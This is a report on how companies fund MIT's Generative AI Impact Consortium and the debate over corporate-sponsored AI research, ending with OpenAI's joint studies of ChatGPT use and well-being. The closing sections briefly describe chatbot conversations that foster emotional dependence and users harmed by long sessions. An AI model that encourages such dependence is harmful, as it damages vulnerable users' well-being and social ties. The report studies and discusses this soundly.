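# How Companies Fund the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium, and the Debate over Corporate-Sponsored AI Research

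## What the consortium is and what its members pay for

The MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium (MGAIC) is a research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that companies pay to join. It funds MIT researchers who work on generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, code or other material on request. MIT launched the consortium in February 2025 with six companies as founding members. One of them was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so the consortium's researchers may end up studying a backer's products.

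Companies have long funded university research, and people have argued about it for roughly as long. Defenders point to the money, data and practical problems that companies bring. Critics worry that a sponsor will pull research towards its own interests by choosing the questions or influencing the answers. How far that worry applies to this consortium depends a good deal on who pays, what they get for it, and who picks the projects. MIT has made a fair amount of this public, but not the price of membership.

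### Where the consortium came from

The consortium grew out of a smaller programme with no corporate members. In July 2023, MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, and its provost (chief academic officer), Cynthia Barnhart, invited MIT's researchers to write short papers on generative AI and offered to fund them (Kornbluth and Barnhart, 2023, *Call for proposals*). Kornbluth and Barnhart wanted to inform public debate and encourage sensible policy.

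MIT received 75 proposals and funded 27 of them with seed grants of $50,000 to $70,000 each. Each team was to produce a ten-page "impact paper" by mid-December. According to MIT News' *MIT scholars awarded seed grants to probe the social implications*, a committee of 19 faculty members from a dozen departments reviewed the proposals. Three committee members first read each proposal, and four professors made the final recommendations. MIT described no role for companies in the selection, though one winning team planned an experiment with Microsoft on how its Copilot assistant affects programmers' productivity. Eleven of the 27 papers had at least one author from the School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences.

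Kornbluth and Barnhart (2023) opened a second round that October in *New call for proposals*. The same committee chose 16 of 53 proposals, again at $50,000 to $70,000 each, according to MIT News' *Second round of seed grants awarded to MIT scholars studying the impact*. The two rounds produced 43 grants, worth between $2.15 million and $3.01 million in total.

The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, credited the university president's administration with the funding in *Kornbluth administration provides seed fund for Artificial Intelligence research* (2024). Thomas Tull, a private donor who sat on an advisory council to MIT's dean of engineering, also contributed to both rounds. When MIT announced the grants, neither he nor the university disclosed how much he had given. Tull told MIT News that he wanted to support a meaningful public discussion of AI and help shape how people use it. He is also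 co-chairman of TWG Global, a holding company with interests in AI, finance, energy and sport, according to the Milken Institute's profile *Thomas Tull*. TWG Global later became one of the consortium's founding members.

The link between the earlier grants and a later sponsor is documented, but it doesn't support strong conclusions. Faculty members chose the papers, and nothing public suggests that Tull's gift came with conditions or led to his company's membership. But MIT didn't fund the early programme entirely with its own money.

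### Who runs it and who belongs to it

When MIT (2025) announced the consortium, it traced the idea to the impact papers and to Generative AI Week, a series of campus events. MIT's Office of Innovation and Strategy leads the consortium, and the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing administers it. Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of engineering and MIT's chief innovation and strategy officer, headed it at the launch and has since become provost. As provost, he was due to open the consortium's second symposium on October 29, 2026, with an account of its first year and its plans for the next, according to MIT's published programme.

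Tim Kraska, a computer scientist, and Vivek Farias, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, direct the consortium's research. The October 2026 programme still listed Kraska as faculty co-lead. At the launch, two deans, Dan Huttenlocher of computing and Georgia Perakis of the Sloan School, chaired a group that oversees the university's generative AI work. Huttenlocher described the consortium's agenda as three questions: what people and AI can do together that neither could do alone, how AI systems and human behaviour affect each other, and how research across disciplines can make AI better and safer. Almost any generative AI project would fit one of these questions, so whoever selects the projects has wide discretion.

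The six original founding members come from quite different businesses:

- Analog Devices, a chipmaker
- The Coca-Cola Company
- OpenAI
- SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms operator
- Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate
- TWG Global

InterSystems, a software company, announced in April 2025 that it had joined as the seventh founding member and the first with a focus on healthcare. The consulting firm McKinsey joined as a "consulting advisor" and listed the founding members separately in its own announcement. It said it hoped to help shape the next wave of innovation and turn wide use of generative AI into real productivity gains. It is not public whether McKinsey pays for the role or contributes advice instead of money.

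OpenAI most obviously stands to gain from favourable research on generative AI, but other members do too. According to the Milken Institute, Tull recently led TWG Global's joint venture with the data company Palantir and its collaboration with xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, to sell AI systems to financial institutions. SK Telecom is investing in AI chips and data centres. Even Coca-Cola, which mostly buys AI, has an interest in the tools working well.

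The consortium's membership is harder to establish in late 2026 than at the launch. The consortium is still active. It helped present a campus forum in spring 2026, and *Exploring the societal impacts of AI* (Daniel, 2026), a report on the forum, named it among MIT's strategic initiatives. InterSystems had a speaker on a panel at the October 2026 symposium, but speaking at a symposium is poor evidence of membership. The same panel included a director from Amazon's cloud business, and MIT News' *What does the future hold for generative AI?* reported that Amazon Robotics' chief technologist gave a keynote at the first symposium in September 2025, yet none of these accounts calls Amazon a member.

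### What each tier gives a company

MIT designed two levels of membership, with founding members getting the larger role. According to the consortium's home page, *Making MGAIC*, they "drive the strategic direction" and fund project ideas from MIT's researchers. The role can also include seats on an advisory board. InterSystems, for example, announced that two of its executives would join the board.

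MIT says companies in the lower tier, called innovation members, can take part in selected activities and submit project ideas, but don't share the founding members' role in steering the consortium. MIT said the tier would open in late 2025, but there is no public sign that it has. The consortium's home page mentions only founding members, and no innovation member was named at the 2025 or 2026 symposium. MIT may have signed some up without announcing it, or it may have postponed the tier.

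The consortium is looking for more companies. In May 2026, MIT advertised for someone to bring in "significant revenue" through memberships, sponsorships and research collaborations (*Assistant Director of Industry Engagements*, 2026). The salary range was $120,440 to $163,200, and candidates needed a record of raising revenue and negotiating with senior executives. The new hire would report to the two faculty co-directors, who lead the consortium's research, and have a looser reporting line to the provost. Having the research leaders supervise the person who recruits paying members makes practical sense, since the recruiter has to know what the faculty can offer, but it also gives those leaders a direct stake in keeping members happy.

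Membership also gives companies contact with faculty and students. Faculty and company staff meet at workshops and symposia, and the consortium supports undergraduate and graduate students who work with professors and "industry mentors". For a company that hires engineers, this contact could matter as much as any single project. Perakis named contact between students and companies as one measure of the consortium's success.

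The members were fairly open about what they wanted. Alan Lee, chief technology officer of Analog Devices, told MIT that his company couldn't hire a leading expert for every unusual problem, but that the consortium would let it reach top researchers and involve them in "addressing problems we care about". Analog Devices therefore expects to influence what some MIT researchers work on. Lee also hoped for better products and faster cycles of design and testing, and said the company wanted to help the world too.

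SK Telecom's aims were even more commercial. Suk-geun Chung, who runs its AI business, hoped membership would make the company more competitive in AI agents, chips, data centres and "physical AI" (AI that acts through machines such as robots). He also wanted to forecast where the technology was going, propose new business models and turn joint work with MIT into products. The company's chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, gave much the same list, plus manufacturing, in Total Telecom's *SKT joins MIT's GenAI Impact Consortium*.

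Coca-Cola spoke of innovating "at the speed of AI" and of using the technology responsibly. It also announced a specific project, "Save the Orange", which FDI Forum's *Coca‑Cola joins MIT AI consortium to tackle global challenges* (2025) describes as part of its membership. Coca-Cola has a business interest in oranges, since it owns the juice brands Simply and Minute Maid, as Food Manufacturing's *Coca‑Cola Joins MIT AI Consortium* notes. The company brought this problem to the consortium, though work that rescues its orange supply may be perfectly good science, and orange growers would presumably welcome it.

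Tata Group said it wanted to work on ethics, data privacy and algorithmic bias, and its definition of success included faster adoption of AI within its own companies. TWG Global mainly wanted to exchange experiences with other executives who were adopting AI. OpenAI spoke only in general terms about linking AI research with the expertise of other industries. These statements show what the companies thought they were buying in February 2025, before the research had started, but they do not show that any company changed a project or a result.

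### How the money reaches a researcher

Member companies pay the consortium, but outsiders can see only part of how it spends the money, because no public budget shows how its income is divided between research, staff, students and events.

Members and faculty then discuss what to work on. When the consortium launched, MIT planned workshops to "identify and prioritize challenges", and Perakis expected companies to talk to each other there as well as to professors. Members probably have the widest influence at this stage, since a topic that nobody raises is unlikely to appear in a call for proposals. This is an inference from how the process works, and there are no public minutes to check it against.

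MIT then invites its researchers to apply. The first call, in early 2025, drew 180 submissions from nearly 250 faculty members, with every school represented, according to *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*, an account by MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. Chandrakasan credited deans from all five schools and the college of computing with shaping and implementing the consortium. For the 2023 papers, MIT published the size of the selection committee and named the four professors who made the final recommendations. It has not said in similar detail who judged the 2025 proposals, or whether members read them before the university made its choice.

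Most of the successful proposals received general seed grants from the consortium, and the department says founding members funded "several more" themselves. A company influences a seed-grant project indirectly, through the consortium's priorities and perhaps its advisory board, whereas a project funded by a founding member exists partly because of that company's own interest.

The number of seed grants is uncertain. MIT EECS reported that 55 of 180 proposals won grants, or about 31%. The MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory that several of the winning teams belong to, reported 36 of the same 180, or 20%, in *Media Lab researchers awarded grants from MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium*. Neither explains the difference. The company-funded projects don't obviously account for it, because EECS counted those separately from its 55.

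It can also be hard to tell which group a project belongs to. The MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium gives two examples of funded projects on its home page without identifying who funded them. One is an AI calculus tutor for high schools where most students belong to minorities. The Media Lab lists it as a seed grant. The other, by the economist Daron Acemoglu and two computer scientists, is about AI that improves people's own decision-making. The home page doesn't show whether it won a general grant or was picked by a founding member.

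By October 2026 the company-funded work had become more prominent. The programme for that month's symposium included two sessions of faculty talks on "member-directed projects", a stronger term than MIT used in 2025, when it described members only as funding projects. The new term might mean only that a company chose a submitted proposal and paid for it, or it might mean that the company helped to set the question or met the researchers regularly as they worked. It is unclear from the programme which is meant, and MIT offered no public stream or recording of the event, to protect privacy and allow candid discussion.

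Joseph Paradiso and Eran Egozy led one of the 2024 impact papers, on generative AI in live music. In 2025 both were on a larger team that won a consortium seed grant for jam_bots, a project to build AI agents that improvise with musicians on stage. A pianist performed with the system at the 2026 campus forum. The consortium seems to have continued work that university and donor money had started, and the project has no apparent link to any company's product. Many of the seed grants may be similar. The projects that members direct give much more reason to worry about sponsors.

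### What membership might cost

Neither MIT nor any member has published the consortium's fee, and MIT hasn't announced the size of the 2025 seed grants. Similar programmes give a sense of how such money can be divided, but they don't show what Analog Devices or OpenAI pays.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is unusually open about its terms. Its 2025 brochure offers companies a membership for $5 million a year, of which $1.155 million, or about 23%, goes into a fund for research shaped to the member's priorities. The member has a strong say over how that fund is spent and a weaker say, or none, over the other $3.845 million. MIT has not published its own fee, and the figure would mean little without a similar breakdown.

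The closest comparison for award size is MIT's climate consortium, which also has corporate members. It gave 20 projects a total of $5 million over two years, an average of $250,000 each, or around four times what an impact paper received.

Applying these figures to the two counts of seed grants gives estimates from $1.8 million, for 36 grants at the lowest impact-paper rate, to $13.75 million, for 55 grants at the climate consortium's average. The true total could fall outside that range, and it would not include the projects that founding members fund themselves. Outsiders can't tell whether the general grants or the member-directed projects receive more money, which makes it hard to judge how much of the research companies steer.

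The MIT Media Lab has had corporate members for decades. In MIT Media Lab's *Member companies*, it offers those at one level a "leading role" in fulfilling its mission. Members also receive royalty-free licences, which let them use the lab's inventions without paying for each use, a right that outside companies don't have.

At the launch of the generative AI consortium, Farias said an "open-source initiative" made sense because progress in generative AI was not zero-sum. Food Manufacturing and FDI Forum, reporting on Coca-Cola's membership, also gave open-source solutions as the aim. These statements don't commit MIT to releasing every result, and its wider rules on patents and publication still govern some questions of ownership even when work is released openly. But if the researchers release their papers and code openly, Coca-Cola's competitors will be able to use them too, without paying.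 The fee would then mostly buy time with the researchers and a say in which problems they take up, which is what Lee described for Analog Devices.

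## How a sponsor could influence research, and what limits it

Even without changing any results, a company that pays for research can influence which questions get money, how researchers interpret their findings, what they publish and when, and what they feel able to say if they hope for another grant. MIT's written rules are strict about publication and researchers' private finances, but they do much less about the choice of questions, where the consortium's members have their clearest role.

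The consortium's membership agreement doesn't appear to be public. Companies that join Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a smaller research programme at MIT's business school, sign a *Membership Application and Agreement* (2025) that is public. It shows how MIT words such contracts, though the consortium's terms may differ.

| Cybersecurity membership | Fee per year | Access to researchers |
|---|---|---|
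| Member, one year | $45,000 | Early findings, reports on work in progress and a chance to comment |
| Member, three years | $35,000 | The same |
| Advisory member, three years | $120,000 | Also research projects "of mutual interest" and a session with a researcher |
| Executive member, three years | $450,000 | Also an invitation to the executive board and quarterly consultations with faculty |

### Choosing the questions

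If a company raises a problem at a workshop and the problem becomes a priority, researchers who need money will write proposals to fit it. Few will write critical proposals, so the company can influence the research without anyone having to reject one.

Founding members of the consortium take part in those early discussions and can also fund projects themselves. Vivek Farias, who co-directs the research, told MIT at the launch that the consortium was working on problems "where our timelines align with industry needs". This focus would tend to favour questions a company wants answered soon over those that take longer to study, such as how several years with an AI tutor affect a child's learning.

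MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support* requires the university to keep control of its own operations and refuse contract terms that would jeopardise its research environment. A proposed project needs a willing laboratory and a supervisor. It must not overload staff or take space from teaching, and it must fit "a balanced, overall program". The balance requirement comes closest to limiting a sponsor-led agenda, but the policy doesn't require anyone to ask what a sponsor stands to gain.

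MIT's *Developing Industry-Sponsored Research Agreements* (2022), a set of slides for its researchers, adds that companies may fund only research meant to advance science for the public good. They can't hire a professor to carry out a predetermined job, and the MIT researcher in charge directs the work. But the researcher and the company first discuss topics of mutual interest, so the company doesn't fund a question that interests only the researcher.

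Under MIT's standard terms, researchers without federal funding need the sponsor's approval before changing the scope or specific aims set out in the agreement. For example, a team testing whether a chatbot speeds up customer service might notice that the staff who use it are learning less about the products. The team could report this, but would need the sponsor's approval to make it the new subject of the grant. It's unclear how the rule works for the consortium's seed grants, which don't have a single sponsor. The rule seems more likely to matter for a project that one founding member pays for.

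In the cybersecurity programme, the directors decide how to spend membership fees, and the work must have "broad significance" for cybersecurity. This limits members' influence, since a fee alone doesn't buy a company its own project. But the agreement also lets members sign separate contracts for sponsored research. The generative AI consortium similarly has both general seed grants and projects that members fund or direct. Even if its directors have full discretion over the seed grants, members could still influence the other projects.

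Releasing the results openly doesn't help with any of this. A team can publish all the code from a project on factory scheduling, but readers still won't learn about the project on layoffs that never got a grant.

### Interpreting the results

If a study finds that staff with an AI assistant finish more work but make more mistakes, the researchers have to decide which finding to put in the title and how much weight to give each mistake. A sponsor who attends the meetings can affect those decisions just by asking reasonable questions.

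Members of Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan see early findings and can comment on how the work relates to "industrial and national needs". Their comments may well improve the research, because a security manager will spot assumptions that no real company meets. Members can also comment before the conclusions are settled, a chance outsiders don't get. The generative AI consortium's workshops and industry mentors could have a similar effect, though there is no public account of members commenting on drafts.

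MIT has long barred sponsors from dictating conclusions. *In the Public Interest* (2002), a report by an MIT faculty committee, lists rules that bar companies from demanding approval over the content of publications or altering the results. The 2022 slides add that research agreements don't guarantee any particular outcome. A member can still persuade a researcher, and a rule against that would also prohibit ordinary discussion.

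MIT's conflict-of-interest rules cover researchers' own finances. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to disclose certain financial interests, and *Disclosure Requirements* requires them to explain how significant ones relate to their university work. *Application of Guiding Principles* is stricter about privately held companies, barring researchers with a relevant financial tie to one from accepting its sponsorship or negotiating with it on MIT's behalf.

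A professor with a stake in an AI start-up therefore couldn't simply take a grant from it. The rules seem to offer much less protection when a professor owns no shares in a company and earns no consulting fees from it, but runs a laboratory on its grants. Universities don't normally treat a grant as a personal financial interest, even when the professor's career depends on it.

A similar rule in MIT's *13.1 Intellectual Property* bars employees who deal with prospective sponsors from having any financial or personal interest in them. The rule presumably covers the consortium's recruiter, who couldn't own shares in a prospective member but would still have the job of getting money from it.

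### Publishing, and when

Researchers have the strongest protection when they publish. MIT's standard terms allow a sponsor only a limited review for proprietary information and a short delay for patent applications. According to the 2002 report, a company then had 30 to 60 days to look for patentable material or its own confidential information, and another 30 to 60 to ask MIT to file for a patent. The whole review was limited to 90 days, although MIT could grant another 30. An AI company may replace the model under study within those four months, though the delay would be short in many other fields.

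The faculty committee knew that even short delays could harm graduate students, who might have to keep results out of conferences or present a thesis in private just as they were starting their careers. MIT refused projects in which students needed a company's confidential information, and it would not require students to sign individual non-disclosure agreements. Those protections matter in the consortium because it puts students in contact with industry mentors.

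MIT's current policy still allows restrictions in rare cases. In 2002 each exception needed the provost's approval, and MIT's committee found none since 1975. If the provost still decides, a consortium member's request for an exception would go to Provost Anantha Chandrakasan, who headed the consortium at its launch. Nothing suggests that any member has made such a request.

MIT owns inventions and software made with consortium or sponsor money, which gives researchers some further protection because a company can't hold back a result by claiming it as property. According to MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*, sponsors receive licences to the software and data that a project agreed to deliver, but not to student theses or journal articles. A sponsor may also seek an exclusive patent licence, which could keep competitors from using an invention but not from reading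 about it.

None of these rules requires anyone to publish, so a team can leave a dull or awkward result unpublished. MIT's open-access policy puts faculty members' articles in a public repository, but it only covers articles that someone has written, and MIT Libraries says the provost's office will waive it for an article if the author gives a reason. A public list of every funded project and its outcome would do more to expose missing results, but the consortium doesn't seem to have published one.

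### Hoping for the next grant

Seed grants run out quickly. A researcher who wants to continue needs more funding, and a founding member that already knows the project is an obvious source. The researcher may then soften a criticism or choose a safer follow-up project. The company doesn't have to ask for this and may never know about it.

A research programme's funding can depend heavily on a few members. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan tells companies in *Join Us* that members provide most of its research funding and that it couldn't do its work without them. Memberships renew automatically, but a company can leave at the end of its term by giving 30 days' notice. Losing one executive member would cost the programme as much per year as losing ten companies on one-year memberships. Nothing suggests that the programme has softened its research to avoid such a loss.

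MIT's 2002 committee worried about "implicit arrangements" with sponsors that went beyond the contract. It proposed explicit standards of conduct and a standing faculty committee to watch for such arrangements. Both are sensible, but they could miss a researcher who keeps quiet in the hope of a grant, because that breaks no contract and leaves no record. MIT also says it needs to disclose who sponsors its research. Disclosure lets readers be more sceptical, but the researcher still needs the money. Longer grants, or follow-up money that MIT controls, would address the incentive to keep quiet more directly.

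### The critics' case, and the replies

There seems to be no published criticism of this consortium by name, but the general case against company funding of AI research is well developed. Critics argue that universities have come to depend on technology companies, that those companies fund research that suits them, and that researchers adapt to this. As a result, they say, the public learns too little about the harms of AI.

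*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) provides much of the evidence for dependence. It checked the tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. In the table, "direct funding" means a grant or award at any point in a career. "Any tie" also includes graduate funding and past employment.

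| Group | Professors | Direct funding, where known | Any tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

At MIT, 22 of the 36 professors with known funding had received money directly, and another 30 had published too little about their funding to tell.

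These numbers are weaker than they look. Abdalla and Abdalla write that a majority of AI ethics faculty look to these companies for money, but 19 of all 49 is only 39%. Professors with ethics papers were also no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so the survey doesn't show that companies targeted ethics. One small award counted the same as years of support. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show who funds these departments now.

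Others have repeated its results less carefully. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), states that 84% of computer science professors receive industry funding. That appears to be the four-university figure for professors with any industry tie, including past jobs. The post also cites an analysis by Birhane and colleagues, which found that nearly 80% of the highly cited machine-learning papers from 2018–19 had corporate ties. Those data are also old, but they support the broad point that industry is heavily involved.

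Defenders can answer that universities need the money. The Tech (2025) reported in November that federal cuts had led universities, including MIT, to shrink many graduate programmes. If a company pays for a student whom a federal grant would once have supported, the research may not happen otherwise. This is probably the best argument for the consortium. But the cuts also make the critics' worry more serious, because researchers with fewer funders have more reason to please those that remain.

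MIT has some other money for AI research. Its Human Insight Collaborative, a programme for the arts, humanities and social sciences, has $3 million a year and funded 31 of 89 proposals in 2025, several of them involving AI. That is too little to replace federal grants, but it can pay for research on questions that no company would bring.

Critics also argue that companies fund research that suits them, partly by comparing them to the tobacco industry. In 1954 American tobacco companies advertised in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. By 1986 their research council boasted of over $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was sound science, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge rejected proposals that recognized nicotine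 as addictive. The industry got credit for supporting science while avoiding the research most likely to hurt it. In a 1990 trial, jurors saw a list of the universities it had funded.

Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies are doing this deliberately. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but there is no similar archive for technology companies. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces. Their closest modern example is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". They suggest that grants to universities may go through similar checks, but give no example. The tobacco history is a useful guide to what to look for, and it shows that a funder can distort a field while paying for good research, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI or Coca-Cola.

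Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, commented on the Princeton CITP post that it contained no evidence of actual control. He argued that universities, companies and governments all want AI systems that are more reliable, easier to explain and better at protecting privacy, so their goals don't conflict. His argument is convincing for much engineering research. Companies also bring things that universities lack, and Chandrakasan listed practical problems, data and expertise when the consortium started. Even Abdalla and Abdalla say that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies guard as trade secrets, though they would rather get that access through legislation.

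Dietterich made an exception for contentious subjects, such as who gains or loses power when companies deploy AI on a huge scale. He wrote that sponsors should have no role in the detailed direction of research on these subjects, and that an advisory committee could provide criticism. A "member-directed" project on such a subject might well give sponsors that role. InterSystems called the consortium's advisory board "independent", but company executives sit on it, so it isn't an obvious substitute for the committee Dietterich suggested.

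Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who later advised the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that technology companies' dominance of the field threatens to deprive the public of "vital knowledge about the costs and consequences of AI". According to Princeton CITP's summary, she says that companies pay for laboratories and academic posts, and that researchers often depend on them for data and computing power.

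Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, describes how companies can influence research without censorship. They reward work they like with salaries, career advancement and prestige, and researchers follow the rewards. This mechanism is plausible. In support, Varma cites the private sector's share of American research and development funding, which is over 70%, and the fall in federal funding from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022. These figures are less persuasive, because companies spend most of their research money on their own laboratories, so the totals don't show much about who pays for university research.

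Government funders have agendas as well. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government pressed universities to treat some results as "sensitive", and MIT's 2002 committee did much of its work in response. The committee advised MIT to keep refusing contracts that let sponsors review results on those grounds. Dietterich argued that peer review largely protects the US National Science Foundation from politics, but he wrote before the 2025 cuts, which showed that a government can shrink the budget even if scientists choose the projects. Still, a government agency that funds chatbot research doesn't usually sell chatbots. A researcher with both government and corporate funding is probably freer than a researcher with only one.

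### Whether several sponsors are safer than one

The consortium can probably survive the loss of a member, unlike a laboratory with a single backer. Its members also have conflicting interests. OpenAI would be unhappy with a finding that xAI's model was better than its own, but TWG Global, xAI's partner, might be pleased. Members that mostly buy AI, such as Coca-Cola, lose money on tools that don't work. Having several sponsors therefore probably helps with research on which product is better or whether a product works.

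Pooling the sponsors' money can cancel out the interests on which they differ, but not the ones they share, and all of them have some stake in wider use of AI. None of them seems likely to propose a study of whether call centres should get rid of AI, or whether governments should restrict automated hiring. Adding a trade union or a patients' group might change that, but adding another company with the same interest wouldn't, and MIT designed the membership for companies.

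Researchers may share the members' outlook without any pressure. At the launch, Tim Kraska, the other co-director, told MIT that people who lost their jobs to early computers had trained for other work. He may well have believed this long before any company joined. If companies prefer to fund people with optimistic views, this selection effect can make the research more optimistic without anyone changing their mind.

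The members' shared interest in AI adoption hasn't kept out every sceptic. Daron Acemoglu, who has publicly doubted the larger claims about AI's economic benefits, is one of the researchers on a funded project. However, having multiple sponsors does little to protect a member-directed project if a single company chose it and pays for it.

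## OpenAI as funder and as subject of study

OpenAI deals with MIT in several ways, only one of them through the consortium. As a founding member, it pays to join and helps set the consortium's direction. Separately, it gives MIT money and access to its models. MIT researchers also study its products, sometimes with OpenAI staff as co-authors. Researchers may need OpenAI's help to see how people use a chatbot, but they don't need Coca-Cola's, even though Coca-Cola may care just as much about what AI research finds.

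### Money and access to models

In March 2025, a month after MIT launched the consortium, OpenAI started its own programme, NextGenAI. The company promised $50 million in research grants, computing funds and API access, which lets researchers' software use OpenAI's models directly (*Introducing NextGenAI*, 2025). The recipients are 15 institutions, including MIT, Harvard, Oxford and the Boston Public Library.

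The MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium is easy to confuse with NextGenAI, which OpenAI also calls a consortium. MIT runs the Generative AI Impact Consortium and collects money from companies, while OpenAI runs NextGenAI and funds several recipients, including MIT. There is no public sign that NextGenAI money pays for the MIT consortium's seed grants.

MIT's students and faculty can use the NextGenAI support to train and adapt their own models and to build applications. An equal split of the $50 million would give each institution about $3.3 million, but OpenAI's announcement has no breakdown. Part of the total is access to OpenAI's products, which presumably costs the company less to provide than it would charge a customer.

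OpenAI's examples of what the partners would do included diagnosing rare diseases, transcribing old books and teaching students to use AI, but not studying whether ChatGPT harms its users. That may mean little, since companies rarely advertise such studies in a launch announcement, and this one lists no restrictions on what researchers may find. Free access could lead to more scrutiny, because a laboratory with OpenAI credits will tend to run its experiments on OpenAI's models. But a laboratory that builds its work around those credits would also be harmed if they stopped.

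### How far the consortium studies OpenAI

The consortium's published aims don't single out any company's products, but a project on its guiding question about AI and human behaviour could easily involve ChatGPT. Two of the funded projects are closely related to OpenAI's business, though neither is a study of OpenAI itself.

The first is "AI Models for Improving Human Agency", by Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Jacob Andreas and Asuman Ozdaglar. According to the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium, the team will work out principles for collaboration between people and AI, develop training methods that favour transparent and predictable systems, and evaluate how AI affects human decisions. The description doesn't say whose models the team will use. A finding that current chatbots weaken people's judgement would be awkward for OpenAI, while a better training method might be useful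 to it.

The second, by Pattie Maes and Manuel Cherep of the MIT Media Lab, is about how AI agents' choices differ from people's. An agent is a system that acts for a user, for example by shopping online. The Media Lab lists the project as a consortium seed grant.

In a closely related paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), Cherep, Maes and Nikhil Singh gave language models a multi-step decision task that other researchers had already used with people. They added nudges, small changes in how options appear, such as labelling one the default. The models' decisions differed from human ones substantially and unpredictably, despite some superficial similarities. This matters to anyone who sells agents, because a shop could use nudges to steer a customer's software.

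The three researchers had already presented work on this paper's subject at a workshop in 2024, before the consortium existed. The consortium's grant therefore looks more like support for an existing line of research than a case of sponsors choosing the question.

The same three researchers, with additional co-authors, then extended this work to consumer choice in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models from three providers and found that nudges still worked on them. Reasoning before choosing made the models less likely to accept a default but more likely to follow social cues. The problem therefore isn't limited to one company, which probably makes it easier for a company to tolerate research on it.

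Nothing public shows that OpenAI chose or directly paid for either project. If membership fees go into a common fund, some of OpenAI's money may have reached the seed grant, along with money from Coca-Cola and the other members.

### The paired studies of ChatGPT

In the best-documented case of OpenAI working with MIT on its own product, two studies from March 2025 examined whether people become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and whether using it makes them lonelier.

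In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use of ChatGPT. They had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user looking for support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". No human read the conversations. The researchers also surveyed users in November 2024 and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. Heavy users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

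Most of these heavy users rarely or never showed a given sign of emotion, but a small group showed it in more than half of their conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey also tended to have more emotional conversations. This suggests that the automatic labels detected real emotion, even though the researchers had checked them against only a small set of examples.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence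 on the chatbot and problematic use.

In the March 2025 version, voice users did somewhat better than text users once the researchers controlled for time spent. The abstract of the revised version reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT made heavy users lonelier. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, and people with less social contact at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. The correlation between time spent with the chatbot and change in social contact was −0.217, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The results do give a reason to study heavy users.

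| | Platform study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | OpenAI, with seven MIT co-authors | MIT Media Lab, with four OpenAI co-authors |
| Main data | Over 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey responses | 981 people and 31,857 conversations |
| Who held the conversations | OpenAI | OpenAI, which passed them to MIT after removing personal details |
| What outsiders can inspect | The instructions for labelling conversations | The plan registered in advance, the questionnaires and the chatbot's instructions |
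| Funder in the acknowledgements | None | None |

The consortium almost certainly had no part in these studies. The survey took place before the consortium existed, and both papers came out less than seven weeks after its launch. Neither the acknowledgements nor the joint announcement mentions it.

OpenAI contributed staff and specially configured accounts to the trial, but that doesn't establish who paid the participants. Those who finished received $100 each, or $98,100 in total, excluding any staff or computing costs.

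Phang and colleagues write that OpenAI and MIT authors worked closely together to design and run the trial and analyse the results, although *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which OpenAI wrote jointly with the Media Lab, credits the trial to the MIT team. OpenAI did more of the work on the platform study. Its authors analysed the usage data, and the MIT authors advised on the survey questions.

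The announcement's emphasis also matters. Its first finding is that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. That is true as a share of conversations, but ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so a pattern affecting one in a thousand of them would have involved 400,000 people. The abstract of the platform study put more weight on the link between very high use and signs of dependence. OpenAI did disclose the worse outcomes with extended use further down the page.

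The results seem to have had little effect inside OpenAI at first. According to the press account *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the study gave safety researchers the idea of nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea stalled for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

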